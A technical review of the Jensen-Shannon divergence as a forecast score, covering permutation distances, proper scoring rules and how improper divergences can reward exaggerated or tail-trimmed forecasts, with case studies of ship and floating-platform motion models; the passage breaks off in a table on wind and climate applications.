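The permutation Jensen-Shannon distance compares the order of neighbouring values and ignores their size. *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (Zunino, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) introduced it by combining the JSD with an existing method of describing a series through ranks. For patterns of three values, the analyst replaces the lowest value in every run of three consecutive values with 0, the middle one with 1 and the highest with 2. The values 4, 1, 6 become 102, a fall followed by a rise past the starting point. The analyst then counts how often each of the six possible patterns occurs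 in each series, computes the JSD between the two sets of frequencies, and takes the square root. Dividing by the square root of ln 2 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table applies this to two short series. Series A, from Zunino and colleagues, is 4, 1, 6, 5, 10, 7, 2, 8, 9, 3. Series B, from *Unveiling Amplitude Distributions via the Ordinal Language of Random Walks* (Mateos Roig, Zunino and Olivares, 2026), is 2, 6, 9, 13, 8, 15, 1, 18, 3, 21.

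| Pattern | Movement | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 012 | Up, then up again | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| 021 | Up, then part of the way down | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| 102 | Down, then up past the start | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 120 | Up, then down past the start | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| 201 | Down, then part of the way up | 0 | 0 |
| 210 | Down, then down again | 1/8 | 0 |

The JSD between the two columns is 0.075 and the normalised distance is 0.33. Eight patterns from each series are far too few to draw a conclusion from, since the sampling floor for the JSD is about 0.16.

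Zunino and colleagues tested the permutation distance on simulated series of 10,000 values by comparing each series with a shuffled copy of itself. The copies had the same values, so an ordinary JSD would have been 0, but the permutation distance clearly distinguished correlated series from their copies. The baseline was the distance between two shuffled copies, which shows how much of the result is noise.

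Longer patterns describe more of the order but need much more data, because the series must be much longer than the number of possible patterns. There are 24 patterns of four values, 720 of six and 5,040 of seven. An earlier method needs fewer patterns because it records only whether each step goes up or down. Mateos, Riveaud and Lamberti (2017), in *Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence*, grouped these steps into words of eight or more. Eight steps give 256 possible words, whereas the nine values they connect have 362,880 possible rank orders.

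The permutation distance cannot detect errors in the values themselves. Doubling every predicted value, or applying any other increasing transformation, leaves the ranks unchanged. The best forecast in the normal example therefore gets the same score before and after stretching, so the distance does not detect under-dispersion caused by shrinking the values. In a series of independent values from any continuous distribution, all patterns are equally likely, so two such series have a distance near 0 however different their value distributions are. A delayed copy of the measured series also scores near 0 over a long record.

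Mateos Roig and colleagues recover information about the values by subtracting the median from a series of independent values and adding up the results step by step. A single large value then moves the running total so far that several smaller ones cannot reverse it, which changes the frequencies of the patterns. For symmetric distributions, the frequencies of three-value patterns still don't depend on the distribution's shape, but those of 12 of the 24 four-value patterns do.

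They applied this to returns of the NASDAQ and S&P 500 stock indices, which they first shuffled to remove any dependence on order. The closest simulated series had heavier tails than a normal distribution, which agrees with earlier research on stock returns. It was no farther from the real data than two simulations of the same kind were from each other.

Measurement noise makes these patterns harder to use for judging forecasts. *Noise Effects on Ordinal Pattern Statistics via Majorization* (2026) proves that noise makes the pattern frequencies more equal under certain noise models. A smooth forecast of a ship's roll could therefore score badly against readings from a noisy sensor even if it predicted the true motion perfectly. Rounding causes a related problem, because an instrument that records wind speed in whole metres per second produces many equal consecutive readings. Zunino and colleagues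 either rank equal values in order of time, which counts a long calm as a steady rise, or add small random numbers to separate them.

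## Whether the score rewards the right forecast

A forecaster who knows that an analyst will use the JSD can sometimes lower the expected score by stating a distribution other than the one they believe in. The gain is negligible when there are many measured values in a few bins, but not when there are few values, in which case the score favours forecasts that leave out rare values. This bias can also affect a ranking of models even if no one tried to exploit it, because a model that produces slightly too few rare values can score better than one that produces the right number.

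### Proper scores for a single outcome

A scoring rule gives a penalty S(Q, y) to a stated distribution Q when the outcome is y. If the forecaster believes that the outcome follows a distribution T, the penalty they expect is S(Q, T), the average of S(Q, y) over outcomes drawn from T. The rule is proper if

S(T, T) ≤ S(Q, T) for every Q and T

so that no other statement has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a higher one.

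Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70 per cent chance that tomorrow's highest wave will exceed some limit. Let q be the probability they state, and let y be 1 if the wave exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. If the penalty is the absolute error |q − y|, the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q. This is 0.42 if they honestly state 70 per cent but 0.30 if they state 100 per cent, so the absolute error is not proper. The Brier score squares the error, which makes the expected penalty 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², and this is lowest at q = 0.7. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

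The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Bröcker and Bach (2025) point out in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* that the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. A forecaster who is not certain therefore has a strong reason not to state a probability of 100 per cent.

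### Extending the idea to histograms

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues extend the definition to divergences. The forecaster states a distribution Q, and the analyst compares it with the histogram P of k measured values, assumed to be independent draws from a distribution T. A divergence d is k-proper if, for every Q and T, the expected value of d(T, P) is no greater than that of d(Q, P). It is asymptotically proper if this holds in the limit as k grows. Asymptotic propriety is a much weaker condition, and an analyst with 30 values may not know whether 30 is close enough to the limit.

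Any proper score yields a divergence that passes for every k. Let S(Q, P) be the average penalty of Q over the k measured values, and define

d(Q, P) = S(Q, P) − S(P, P)

The subtracted term is the penalty that the measured histogram would have received as a forecast. It makes the divergence zero for a perfect match but does not depend on Q, so the forecaster can influence only S(Q, P). The expected value of S(Q, P) is S(Q, T), which is lowest at Q = T because the score is proper. This also holds for correlated time series, because the values don't have to be independent as long as each follows T.

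For the logarithmic score, S(Q, P) is −Σ Pᵢ ln Qᵢ and S(P, P) is the entropy of P. Their difference is KL(P||Q), with the measured distribution first. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the arguments in the opposite order, but the later review gives the correct order. The order matters because, with a single measured value, KL(Q||P) would be infinite for every forecast that spreads its probability over more than one bin.

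The JSD has no such derivation. Together with the KL divergence, the total variation and the square of the Hellinger distance, it belongs to the f-divergences, which Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, define as sums of the form Σ Qᵢ φ(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. For the JSD,

φ(t) = ½ [ t ln t − (1 + t) ln((1 + t)/2) ]

According to the review, the KL divergence is the only f-divergence that corresponds to a proper score. Jiao and colleagues proved a closely related result, that the KL divergence is, up to a constant factor, the only f-divergence that is also a Bregman divergence, even with just two bins. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and the divergences that proper scores yield on a histogram have the same form.

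Part of the difficulty is that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric. The review proves that, under mild conditions, a proper score has a symmetric divergence only if it is equivalent to a kernel score, which is built from a measure of dissimilarity between pairs of values. Averaging two KL divergences against a mixture makes the result symmetric and finite, but it is no longer guaranteed to be proper.

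The JSD is also connected to proper scores through the classifier that predicts which series a value came from, because that classifier's log loss is a proper score. *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* (2019) uses this connection to derive divergences from proper scores. But the proper score there applies to the classifier's probabilities, not to the forecaster's stated distribution.

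### A 70 per cent belief and one observation

The lack of a guarantee does not prove that the JSD fails, but a single yes-or-no observation does. The measured histogram then has all its weight on what happened. Let f be the probability that the forecaster gave to that outcome. The mixture has a share of (1 + f)/2 there and (1 − f)/2 in the other bin, so

JSD = ½ ln(2/(1 + f)) + ½ [ f ln(2f/(1 + f)) + (1 − f) ln 2 ]

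Collecting the terms with ln 2 gives

JSD = ln 2 + ½ [ f ln f − (1 + f) ln(1 + f) ]

If the forecaster states 70 per cent, f is 0.7 when the wave exceeds the limit and 0.3 when it does not. The table gives the scores for three stated probabilities, with the expected values calculated from the forecaster's true belief of 70 per cent.

| Stated probability | JSD if exceeded | JSD if not | Expected JSD | Expected log score |
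|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.117 | 0.342 | 0.185 | 0.611 |
| 82% | 0.067 | 0.441 | 0.179 | 0.653 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.208 | infinite |

A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 70 per cent chance can lower the expected JSD from 0.185 to 0.179 by stating 82 per cent, although this raises the expected log score. The JSD rewards this exaggeration because it penalises a low probability for the actual outcome too lightly. As the probability f given to the actual outcome rises, the JSD falls at a rate of ½ ln((1 + f)/f). At the honest forecast, this rate is 0.444 for the outcome with a probability of 0.7 and 0.733 for the one with 0.3. Weighted by the forecaster's beliefs, the gain from a slight exaggeration is 0.7 × 0.444 = 0.311 and the loss is 0.3 × 0.733 = 0.220. Under the log score the rate is 1/f, so both products are 1 and the forecaster gains nothing from a slight exaggeration.

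The exaggeration grows with confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 60 per cent chance can expect the best score by stating about 66 per cent. The best statement is about 94 per cent for a belief of 80 per cent, and about 99.8 per cent for a belief of 90 per cent.

Taking the square root makes the problem worse. For the 70 per cent belief, the expected Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.415 for an honest forecast and falls to 0.250 at 100 per cent. An analyst who averages the distance over many single events would therefore prefer a forecaster who always claimed certainty to one who correctly stated 70 per cent.

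### How more observations remove the incentive

As the number of measured values in the same bins grows, the histogram P converges to T. The JSD of the honest forecast then approaches 0, while the JSD of any other forecast approaches a positive number. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that a divergence is asymptotically proper if it behaves this way and has an upper limit, as the JSD does.

An approximation shows how quickly the incentive fades. The JSD changes with the stated share Qᵢ at a rate of ½ ln(Qᵢ/Mᵢ), apart from a constant that keeps the shares adding up to 1. The measured share inside Mᵢ is noisy, and because the logarithm bends downwards, noise lowers the average of ln Mᵢ. The effect is strongest in rare bins, where the noise is large relative to the share. Stating the full share of a rare bin therefore costs more than it should. Expanding the logarithms to second order gives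 the best statement for B bins and k independent values:

Qᵢ ≈ Tᵢ + (B Tᵢ − 1)/(4k)

The formula raises the shares of bins that have more than the average share and lowers the others. For a believed share of 70 per cent, it gives about 71 per cent with ten observations and 70.1 per cent with a hundred. The advantage of exaggerating shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/k². At a hundred observations it is less than a millionth, compared with an expected JSD of 0.00125 for the honest forecast.

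JSD can reward a forecaster for understating rare values. With 30 measured values and ten bins, a forecaster who believes that 2 per cent of values lie in an outer bin should state only about 1.3 per cent. If they expect an average of only 0.1 values in that bin over the whole record, the approximation breaks down. Solving directly for one such bin in a long record shows that they should state less than a hundredth of the share they believe. They could thus omit the rarest extremes and expect a slightly better JSD. Dividing a longer record into ever narrower bins would keep creating such bins, so the incentive disappears as the record grows only if the bins stay fixed.

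For a correlated series, k in the formula is roughly the effective size, so the incentive is larger than the number of readings suggests.

### Other distances between distributions

An analyst who wants to keep the histograms but use a proper divergence can choose the Brier divergence, Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ)², which is symmetric, always finite and k-proper for every k. But it gives a difference of 0.1 the same weight in a rare bin as in a common one. In the four-bin roll example, the two outer bins account for half of the Brier divergence, compared with about 93 per cent of the JSD.

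The integrated quadratic distance needs no bins. With F and G again standing for the cumulative shares of the measured and predicted values, it is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) and many other papers call the integrated quadratic distance the Cramér distance. It comes from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters use for quantities such as temperature. The CRPS is the same integral with a single measured value y in place of the measured distribution, so F jumps from 0 to 1 at y. The integrated quadratic distance is the average CRPS over all the measured values, minus a part that does not depend on the forecast, so the distance and the average CRPS rank forecasts in the same order. For a forecast that names a single value, the CRPS is the absolute error.

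| Measure | Proper for k values | Units | Needs bins | If the distributions do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P\|\|Q) | Every k | Nats | Yes, or densities | Infinite |
| JSD | Only in the limit | Nats | Yes, or densities | ln 2 |
| Brier divergence | Every k | None | Yes | At most 2 |
| Hellinger distance | Only in the limit | None | Yes, or densities | 1 |
| Integrated quadratic distance | Every k | Those of the variable | No | Grows with the gap |
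| Wasserstein distance | Only in the limit | Those of the variable | No | Grows with the gap |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Only in the limit | None | No | 1 |

The last column matters for badly biased forecasts. The two water temperature forecasts with biases of 5 and 50 degrees have the same JSD, but their integrated quadratic distances are 3.7 and 48.7 degrees if the values are spread evenly over their ranges.

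The Wasserstein distance is also sensitive in this way, but it is not a proper score. In the simplest counterexample from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecast of this true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from a single measured value, while a forecast of exactly 0.5 has an expected distance of only 1/4. In simulations with k measured values, a forecast of k evenly spaced points scored better than the true distribution for every k up to 25. They conclude that the Wasserstein distance encourages under-dispersed simulations.

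The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between F and G, fails in the opposite direction. For the same single value, putting half the probability at 0 and half at 1 gives an expected distance of 1/2, against 3/4 for the honest forecast. A similar trick works for up to five values. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

√[ ½ Σ (√Pᵢ − √Qᵢ)² ]

If a forecaster believes an event has a 25 per cent chance, stating 10 per cent instead reduces the expected distance to a single observation from 0.451 to 0.377. In simulations, the false forecast also scored better with 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations.

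The same fault appears when a program learns by minimising a distance. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for any number of samples, there is an uncertain event for which minimising the expected Wasserstein distance from the samples gives a forecast of certainty. For example, if the true chance of a "yes" is 94 per cent, ten observations will all be "yes" more than half the time, so a forecast of 100 per cent minimises the expected distance. They also trained neural networks to predict the year in which a song was written. The network trained on the Wasserstein distance from samples did significantly worse than the one trained on the integrated quadratic distance, even when they judged both by the Wasserstein distance.

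### Fifteen climate models and thirty summers

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues applied their recommendation to simulations of Europe's hottest day of the year. They took one run from each of 15 climate models and collected the annual maximum temperatures from 1961 to 1990 in 154 grid boxes. The reference data came from ERA-40 and NCEP-1, two reconstructions of past weather. For each box, they computed the integrated quadratic distance between the simulated and reconstructed maxima, then averaged the distances over all the boxes.

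Three models, from Germany, the United States and Japan, were about as close to the reference reconstructions as the reconstructions were to each other, so a closer match would have meant little.

The average over the 154 boxes approximates the expected divergence for k = 30, the number of values in each box, rather than for k = 4,620. It therefore keeps any bias in that expectation, and an improper divergence would favour the wrong model more reliably as the number of boxes grew. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues did not also rank the models by an improper divergence, so their results do not show whether the order would have changed. Climate researchers still use the Wasserstein distance to evaluate climate models, for example in *Ranking IPCC Models Using the Wasserstein Distance* (2020) and *Validating Climate Models with Spherical Convolutional Wasserstein Distance* (2024).

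They also ranked the models by the squared difference between the simulated and reconstructed means, and got a similar order. This squared difference is a k-proper divergence too, so a forecaster cannot lower its expected value by lying. But it ignores spread and shape, so the forecaster can state any spread without penalty.

In *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) found that the integrated quadratic distance is not very sensitive to spread either. They revisited a later evaluation of 29 climate models and split each distance into a part due to shifted values and a part due to a different spread. Most models were consistently too warm or consistently too cool, and their temperatures varied more than the measured ones. This excess variation contributed almost nothing to the integrated quadratic distance but contributed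 more to the Wasserstein distance, under which the model HadCM3 ranked considerably lower.

### Choosing between two wrong forecasts

Propriety guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Real forecasts are never exactly right, and two proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently, however much data the analyst has. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) shows that the CRPS ranks a forecast that is too narrow above one that is too wide by the same factor, while the log score usually ranks them the other way round.

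The next table shows this for normal distributions with the correct mean and a true standard deviation of 1.

| Forecast's standard deviation | KL(P\|\|Q) | Integrated quadratic distance | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.046 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.092 | 0.093 |

The JSD is the same in both rows because it is symmetric and does not depend on the scale of the values. So with plenty of data, the JSD, which is improper, is the only one of the three scores that gives the two errors the same value. An analyst who considers a forecast with half the true spread as bad as one with twice the spread could count this in its favour.

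Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in the summer temperature maxima of 30 recent climate models. When they replaced distributions that were too wide with ones too narrow by the same factor, the average integrated quadratic distance improved for all 30 models. Widening the distributions that were too narrow improved the average KL divergence for all 30. Among ten leading forecasters of Covid-19 deaths, the four who stated the widest distributions ranked on average two places higher by the log score than by the CRPS.

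### Ranking, testing and diagnosis

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues object to improper divergences only for ranking, and note that the concern may not apply to statistical tests. Impropriety cannot cause false alarms in a test based on the JSD, because the chance scores used for comparison come from the same formula. At worst, it makes the test less likely to detect a forecast with slightly too few rare values when the record is short.

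Using the score for diagnosis is even safer, because an engineer who examines each bin's contribution to find out why a model's histogram is wrong is not choosing between competitors, so no one has an incentive to distort a forecast.

A ranking can be wrong even when every forecaster is honest, because picking the lowest JSD from many candidate models has the same effect as a forecaster adjusting their stated forecast to lower the score. The risk is greatest when each comparison uses a few dozen effective values and the candidates differ mainly in their tails. For two ship models with thousands of effective values in ten well-filled bins, the bias is far smaller than the sampling noise. In doubtful cases, the analyst can compute the integrated quadratic distance from the same two series. If it ranks the models differently, the analyst can check the histograms to see whether the model with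 the lowest JSD has too few extreme values.

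## Ship and floating-platform motion

A research group at the Institute of Marine Engineering in Rome scores its predictions of ship and platform motion with a pointwise error, an error in the extremes and the JSD. Which model is best often depends on the score.

The predicted series include roll (tilting from side to side), pitch (the bow rising and falling), heave (vertical motion) and the loads in mooring lines. Irregular waves are roughly a sum of many regular waves with random timing, so the motion never settles into a repeating cycle. Models are used for two tasks, forecasting and simulation. In forecasting, the model uses the last few minutes of motion to predict the next half-minute or so, for example for an onboard controller. In simulation, the model also receives the waves that reach the hull and calculates the response for as long as the wave record lasts. Engineers call fitting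 a simulation model "system identification", and use the fitted model as a quick substitute for a detailed simulation or a tank test.

### A linear rule for the next time step

The Rome group's method is dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear rule that advances the recorded state by one time step. Let xⱼ be the list of measured variables at step j, and uⱼ the list of outside influences, such as wave height and rudder angle. The program finds the matrices A and B for which

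xⱼ₊₁ ≈ A xⱼ + B uⱼ

fits the training record best by least squares. For forecasting, the program leaves out the second term. It also adds delayed copies of the state to xⱼ, meaning the values from a number of earlier steps. A single roll angle does not show whether the ship is rolling to port or to starboard, but two successive angles do, and longer histories let a linear rule imitate more complicated motion. To predict, the program applies the rule again and again to its own output. In Palma, Serani and colleagues (2025), *Model-free system identification of surface ships in waves*, fitting the matrices took about 0.7 seconds on a laptop and predicting a whole test sequence took about 0.04 seconds.

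Without outside influences, the rule splits the motion into patterns, each of which grows or shrinks by a fixed factor at every step. If the factor is slightly too small, the forecast soon fades to a flat line at the mean. The group uses 32 steps per wave period, so a pattern that keeps 97 per cent of its size at each step has 38 per cent left after one period and 2 per cent after four. This fault is easy to miss with a pointwise error.

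### Three scores for different faults

The first score is the NRMSE, averaged over all the variables. The second is the normalised average minimum/maximum absolute error (NAMMAE), called the extremes error here. For one variable it is

( |min y − min x| + |max y − max x| ) / (2kσ)

where x and y are the measured and predicted values, σ is the standard deviation of the measured values and k is a constant. The third score is the JSD in nats, also averaged over the variables.

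The constant k, which also appears in the NRMSE but not in the JSD, differs between papers. It is 1 in the 2024 destroyer forecasts and in *System Identification of a Moored ASV with Recessed Moon Pool*, but 8 in the 2025 ship study, where an NRMSE of 0.07 therefore means an error of 0.56 standard deviations. Comparing the printed values directly would make the 2025 predictions look far more accurate than they are.

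Palma and colleagues write that the NRMSE reacts to errors in phase, frequency and amplitude but cannot separate them, and that the extremes error shows whether the prediction covers the right range, regardless of timing. They call the JSD "ineffective in detecting phase errors" and "scarcely able to detect infrequent but large amplitude errors".

The JSD is sensitive to errors in frequency, as they also say, but only for short records. Suppose the measured series is a sine wave and the predicted one has the same amplitude but twice the period. Over one measured period, the prediction may complete only its positive half, and with five bins the JSD is 0.19. Over many periods, the two waves have the same distribution of values, so the JSD is 0.

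### Pooled records and short windows

The 2025 ship study simulates a naval destroyer in very rough seas, with 7-metre waves from the side and slightly behind, close to the condition that causes the largest roll. The reference data are 49 runs of TEMPEST, a ship-motion program, each covering about 20 waves. Palma and colleagues used 25 runs for training, 12 for choosing the settings and 12 for testing. The model received the rudder angle and the wave height at the ship's centre and had to reproduce heave, roll, pitch, yaw and two velocities over 15 waves.

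They tried 294 combinations of training length and delays. The combination with the lowest NRMSE had an average JSD of 0.047, while the one with the lowest JSD had a JSD of 0.037 and an NRMSE only 4 per cent higher. They also averaged 100 predictions made with settings from the most promising range. The averaged prediction had a lower NRMSE and a lower extremes error than any single combination, and its JSD of 0.039 was the second lowest.

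A second calculation for the averaged prediction gave a JSD of only 0.0077. Here the aim was to find out whether the fast model could replace TEMPEST as a source of statistics. The calculation used a block bootstrap with 100 resampled series. The value distributions were smooth curves from a normal kernel with bandwidth

h = σ n^(−1/5)

which is about 0.18 standard deviations for 5,000 values. The six variables scored between 0.0045 for forward speed and 0.0103 for pitch.

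The same kind of prediction scores 0.039 or 0.0077, depending on the calculation. A window of 15 waves contains 480 readings but far fewer independent ones, so sampling noise raises its score. Pooling windows can also cancel errors in opposite directions, as pooling the hours of the day does. The kernel may also account for part of the gap, since the paper specifies it only for the second calculation. The lower figure is closer to what a designer wants to know, but it is not comparable with another study's window scores.

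The 95 per cent interval for the average JSD runs from 0.0068 to 0.0172. Palma and colleagues see it as a sign of reliability that 0.0077 is near the lower end. This is weak evidence, because resampling noise tends to increase JSD and would extend the interval upwards for a mediocre model as well.

The moored-vessel study used measurements from a real vessel, 1.4 metres long, with an opening through the hull in which water sloshes. Elastic lines held it in a towing tank while a wave generator produced three runs of irregular waves. The first half of each run was used for training and the second for testing. The NRMSE and the extremes error were calculated over windows of 15 wave periods, about 25 seconds. The JSD was calculated from the joined test series, with a bootstrap and kernel density estimates much like those in the destroyer study.

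| Variable of the moored vessel | JSD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surge (forward and backward motion) | 0.0026 | 0.0010 to 0.0061 |
| Heave | 0.0031 | 0.0013 to 0.0061 |
| Pitch | 0.0035 | 0.0017 to 0.0076 |
| Pitch acceleration | 0.0086 | 0.0028 to 0.0181 |
| Load in the bow line | 0.0186 | 0.0099 to 0.0302 |
| Load in the stern line | 0.0274 | 0.0185 to 0.0387 |

The two mooring loads have by far the highest scores, about four and six times the average of the nine motion variables, although the paper describes them as an order of magnitude above the rest. The loads also account for most of the pointwise error and the extremes error. The mooring lines lay at the water surface, where waves alternately covered and exposed them, and they sometimes went slack. The measured tension therefore jumped in ways that had little to do with the vessel's motion, and a smooth linear model could not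 reproduce the jumps. So the high JSD partly reflects the quality of the measurements.

The moored-vessel study then applied the model, trained only on irregular waves, to regular ones. The NRMSE rose slightly and the error in the extremes fell. The study attributes this to predicted mooring loads that were more out of phase with the measured ones but still reached roughly the right peaks. The JSD could have shown whether the values between the peaks were also right, but the study reports it only for irregular waves.

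### Forecasts that fade to zero

The group began using the three scores together in 2024, taking the first two from its own earlier work and the JSD from the force-correction study by Marlantes and colleagues. In one of the first applications, Palma and colleagues forecast the motion of the same destroyer without knowing the coming waves. They used data from three simulation programs and started forecasts at 250 different moments, each time fitting a new rule to the last few waves.

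The forecasts became much less accurate over longer windows, but the JSD hardly rose. On data from the program ShipMo3D, the NRMSE of the averaged forecast nearly doubled, from 0.41 over one wave period to 0.80 over five, while the JSD went from 0.031 to 0.036. Much of the added error was probably in the timing, which the JSD does not measure. Longer windows also have less sampling noise, which lowers the JSD and may have hidden some real worsening of the predicted distribution. The paper does not give the bins or bandwidth used to compute the JSD, so the size of this noise is hard to estimate.

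On data from the most detailed program, averaging lowered the NRMSE over one wave period but raised the JSD. It also raised the extremes error slightly, from 0.257 to 0.274. Over five periods, averaging lowered the extremes error from 0.466 to 0.409, but the JSD was still slightly higher than that of the best single setting (0.0375 against 0.0353).

The scores disagree most clearly in Palma, Bardazzi and colleagues (2024), *Analysis, forecasting and system identification of a floating offshore wind turbine*. The data are 12 hours of measurements in extreme weather from a scale prototype moored off Naples. They include tensions in the mooring and the counterweight cables, the platform's motion, the wind and waves, and the turbine's speed and power. The group tested forecasts over four wave periods (about 30 seconds) from 100 random starting points. For simulation, it used the measured wind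 and waves as inputs and predicted 20 wave periods (about 146 seconds).

The next table compares the best settings by each score with the average of 100 settings. The destroyer rows are from the 2025 study. The NRMSE and extremes error are as printed, and each paper's values use that paper's constant k.

| Prediction | Setting | NRMSE | Extremes error | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyer, simulation | Lowest NRMSE | 0.073 | 0.0084 | 0.047 |
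| | Lowest JSD | 0.075 | 0.0080 | 0.037 |
| | Average of 100 | 0.069 | 0.0073 | 0.039 |
| Turbine, forecast | Lowest NRMSE | 0.124 | 0.026 | 0.200 |
| | Lowest JSD | 0.168 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| | Average of 100 | 0.148 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Turbine, simulation | Lowest NRMSE | 0.118 | 0.022 | 0.073 |
| | Lowest JSD | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| | Average of 100 | 0.131 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

The turbine forecast with the lowest NRMSE has nearly three times the JSD of the best setting. It combined a short training record with a long history of delayed copies, and Palma and colleagues found that such combinations produced many forecasts that quickly faded to zero. They give k as 10 but also put the NRMSE of a faded forecast at about an eighth, which fits a k of 8. With k = 8, the lowest NRMSE, 0.124, equals an error of 0.99 standard deviations, almost the same as a flat line at the mean. With k = 10,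 the forecast is worse than a flat line. If the group had used pointwise error alone, they would have chosen a model that often predicts no motion. The problem is as clear in the extremes error as in the JSD.

The setting with the lowest JSD may not produce useful forecasts. Its NRMSE with k = 8 is 1.34 standard deviations, close to the 1.41 expected from random draws from the measured values. The 1.34 is an average over 15 variables. Errors were largest for wind speed, turbine speed and power, which have no regular rhythm over half a minute. In strong wind, the turbine's control system also limits its speed and power. The forecasts were more accurate in their first seconds, but anyone using this model in a controller that relies on timing would first need to know the NRMSE of each variable at each lead time.

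In the simulation task, a high pointwise error matters less. Palma and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions did not match the measurements in phase, but found them statistically very similar. A bootstrap like the one in the destroyer study gave an average JSD of 0.0058 over 11 variables. The highest score, 0.022, was again for a mooring load, and the others were below 0.008. Such a model could be adequate for life-cycle assessment and maintenance planning, which the paper names as uses, despite the phase mismatch.

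### The claim that the JSD is sensitive to the tails

Marlantes and colleagues, whose study introduced the JSD to this group, call it "a more powerful measure of performance" than the root mean square error and the largest single error. They consider it especially useful because it is sensitive to the tails of the response distribution, from which designers take their extreme loads. This seems to contradict the Rome group's warning about infrequent large errors.

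The proposed model combines a simple equation of motion with a small neural network that predicts the force missing from the equation. It was trained on 150 seconds of detailed simulation of the 100-metre ship in one sea condition, then tested in nine, with wave heights from 2 to 6 metres. The comparison model was an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, which predicted the motion directly from the waves. The two models had similar root mean square errors and largest errors in many conditions, but the combined model had a lower JSD in all nine, computed over the last 500 seconds of each run. In low waves, the LSTM predicted too few large heave accelerations.

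The best amount of history to give the neural network also depended on the score. The two pointwise errors were lowest with about 10 time steps, or one second, while the JSD was lowest with about 50, especially for heave. Marlantes and colleagues expected the longer history to give better extreme values, but did not test this with a direct measure of the extremes, such as the 99th percentile. They used 10 steps for the nine-condition comparison.

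In a simpler test, they trained models of an oscillator on 1-metre waves and applied them to waves as low as 1 centimetre. The JSD of several models rose sharply in the low waves, which they attribute mainly to errors in the tails. But their two pointwise error measures are in the units of the response, so they shrink with it, whereas the JSD does not depend on scale. A model that predicts twice the true motion in very small waves has a tiny error in metres and a JSD of about 0.09. An NRMSE would also have shown this fault, so the example does not show that the JSD is especially sensitive to tails.

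The formula gives a more direct test. Suppose a forecast has no values in a tail that contains 1 per cent of the measured ones. That tail adds

½ × 0.01 × ln 2 = 0.0035

to the JSD. If the missing percentage is spread evenly over the other bins, they add almost nothing. A bias of one sixth of a standard deviation would cost about as much. The amount is also less than the sampling floor for many records of realistic length, although a simulation that follows the same waves as the reference has less noise than the floor suggests.

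The table compares this fault with three others, for 1,000 independent, normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1. The late prediction uses an oscillating series instead, because a delay makes sense only for such a series. The extremes error uses k = 1, and the bins are half a standard deviation wide.

| Fault in an otherwise perfect prediction | RMSE | Extremes error | JSD |
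|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 1% of values cut down to the 99th percentile | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.004 |
| All values 20% too small | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.011 |
| One tenth of a period late | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| A single false value of 10 | 0.32 | 3.4 | 0.0003 |

Cutting off the highest values raises the JSD by slightly more than 0.0035 because those values pile up in the bin below. In the last row, a single absurd value dominates the extremes error and raises the RMSE considerably but barely changes the JSD, which supports the Rome group's warning.

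The claim by Marlantes and colleagues holds in two narrower senses. First, a missing value raises the JSD more in a tail than in the centre. Losing 1 per cent of all values from a bin that should hold 1 per cent adds 0.0035, while the same loss from a bin that should hold 20 per cent adds about 0.00006, so the loss in the tail has more than 50 times the effect.

The JSD can also reveal errors in the distribution that timing errors would hide in the RMSE. The averaged destroyer prediction of 2025 has an RMSE of about 0.554 standard deviations. If its highest values were also cut off, and this new error were unrelated to the existing ones, the RMSE would rise only to 0.556, while the pooled JSD of 0.0077 would rise by roughly half. An engineer comparing two models on a long record could see that difference in the JSD but not in the RMSE.

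The extremes error is much more sensitive than either, but it depends on just two values from each series. A single wave can raise or lower it by chance, and it would not detect the problem if a model reached the right maximum once but produced far too few large rolls. The JSD uses all the values, so it would increase if that shortage were large enough.

None of the three scores can confirm a design load. A missing tail adds about 0.35 times its share of the values to the JSD, so a tail with one value in 10,000 adds only 0.000035. A load that a ship meets once in 25 years occurs about once in 100 million waves, far more than any of these records contains. Designers extrapolate to such loads from the upper part of the distribution, so they could directly compare high percentiles or the fraction of time above several thresholds.

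## Wind, climate, electricity and gap-filled records

In other fields, researchers have applied the JSD formula to hours of the day, single time steps and ranks, as well as to the pooled values of a predicted and a measured series. The last column of the table shows whether a value predicted at the wrong time or place can raise the score.

| Application | What the two distributions contain | Categories | Do misplaced values count? |
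|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model winds | All simulated and all reference values in a region | Wind speeds | No |
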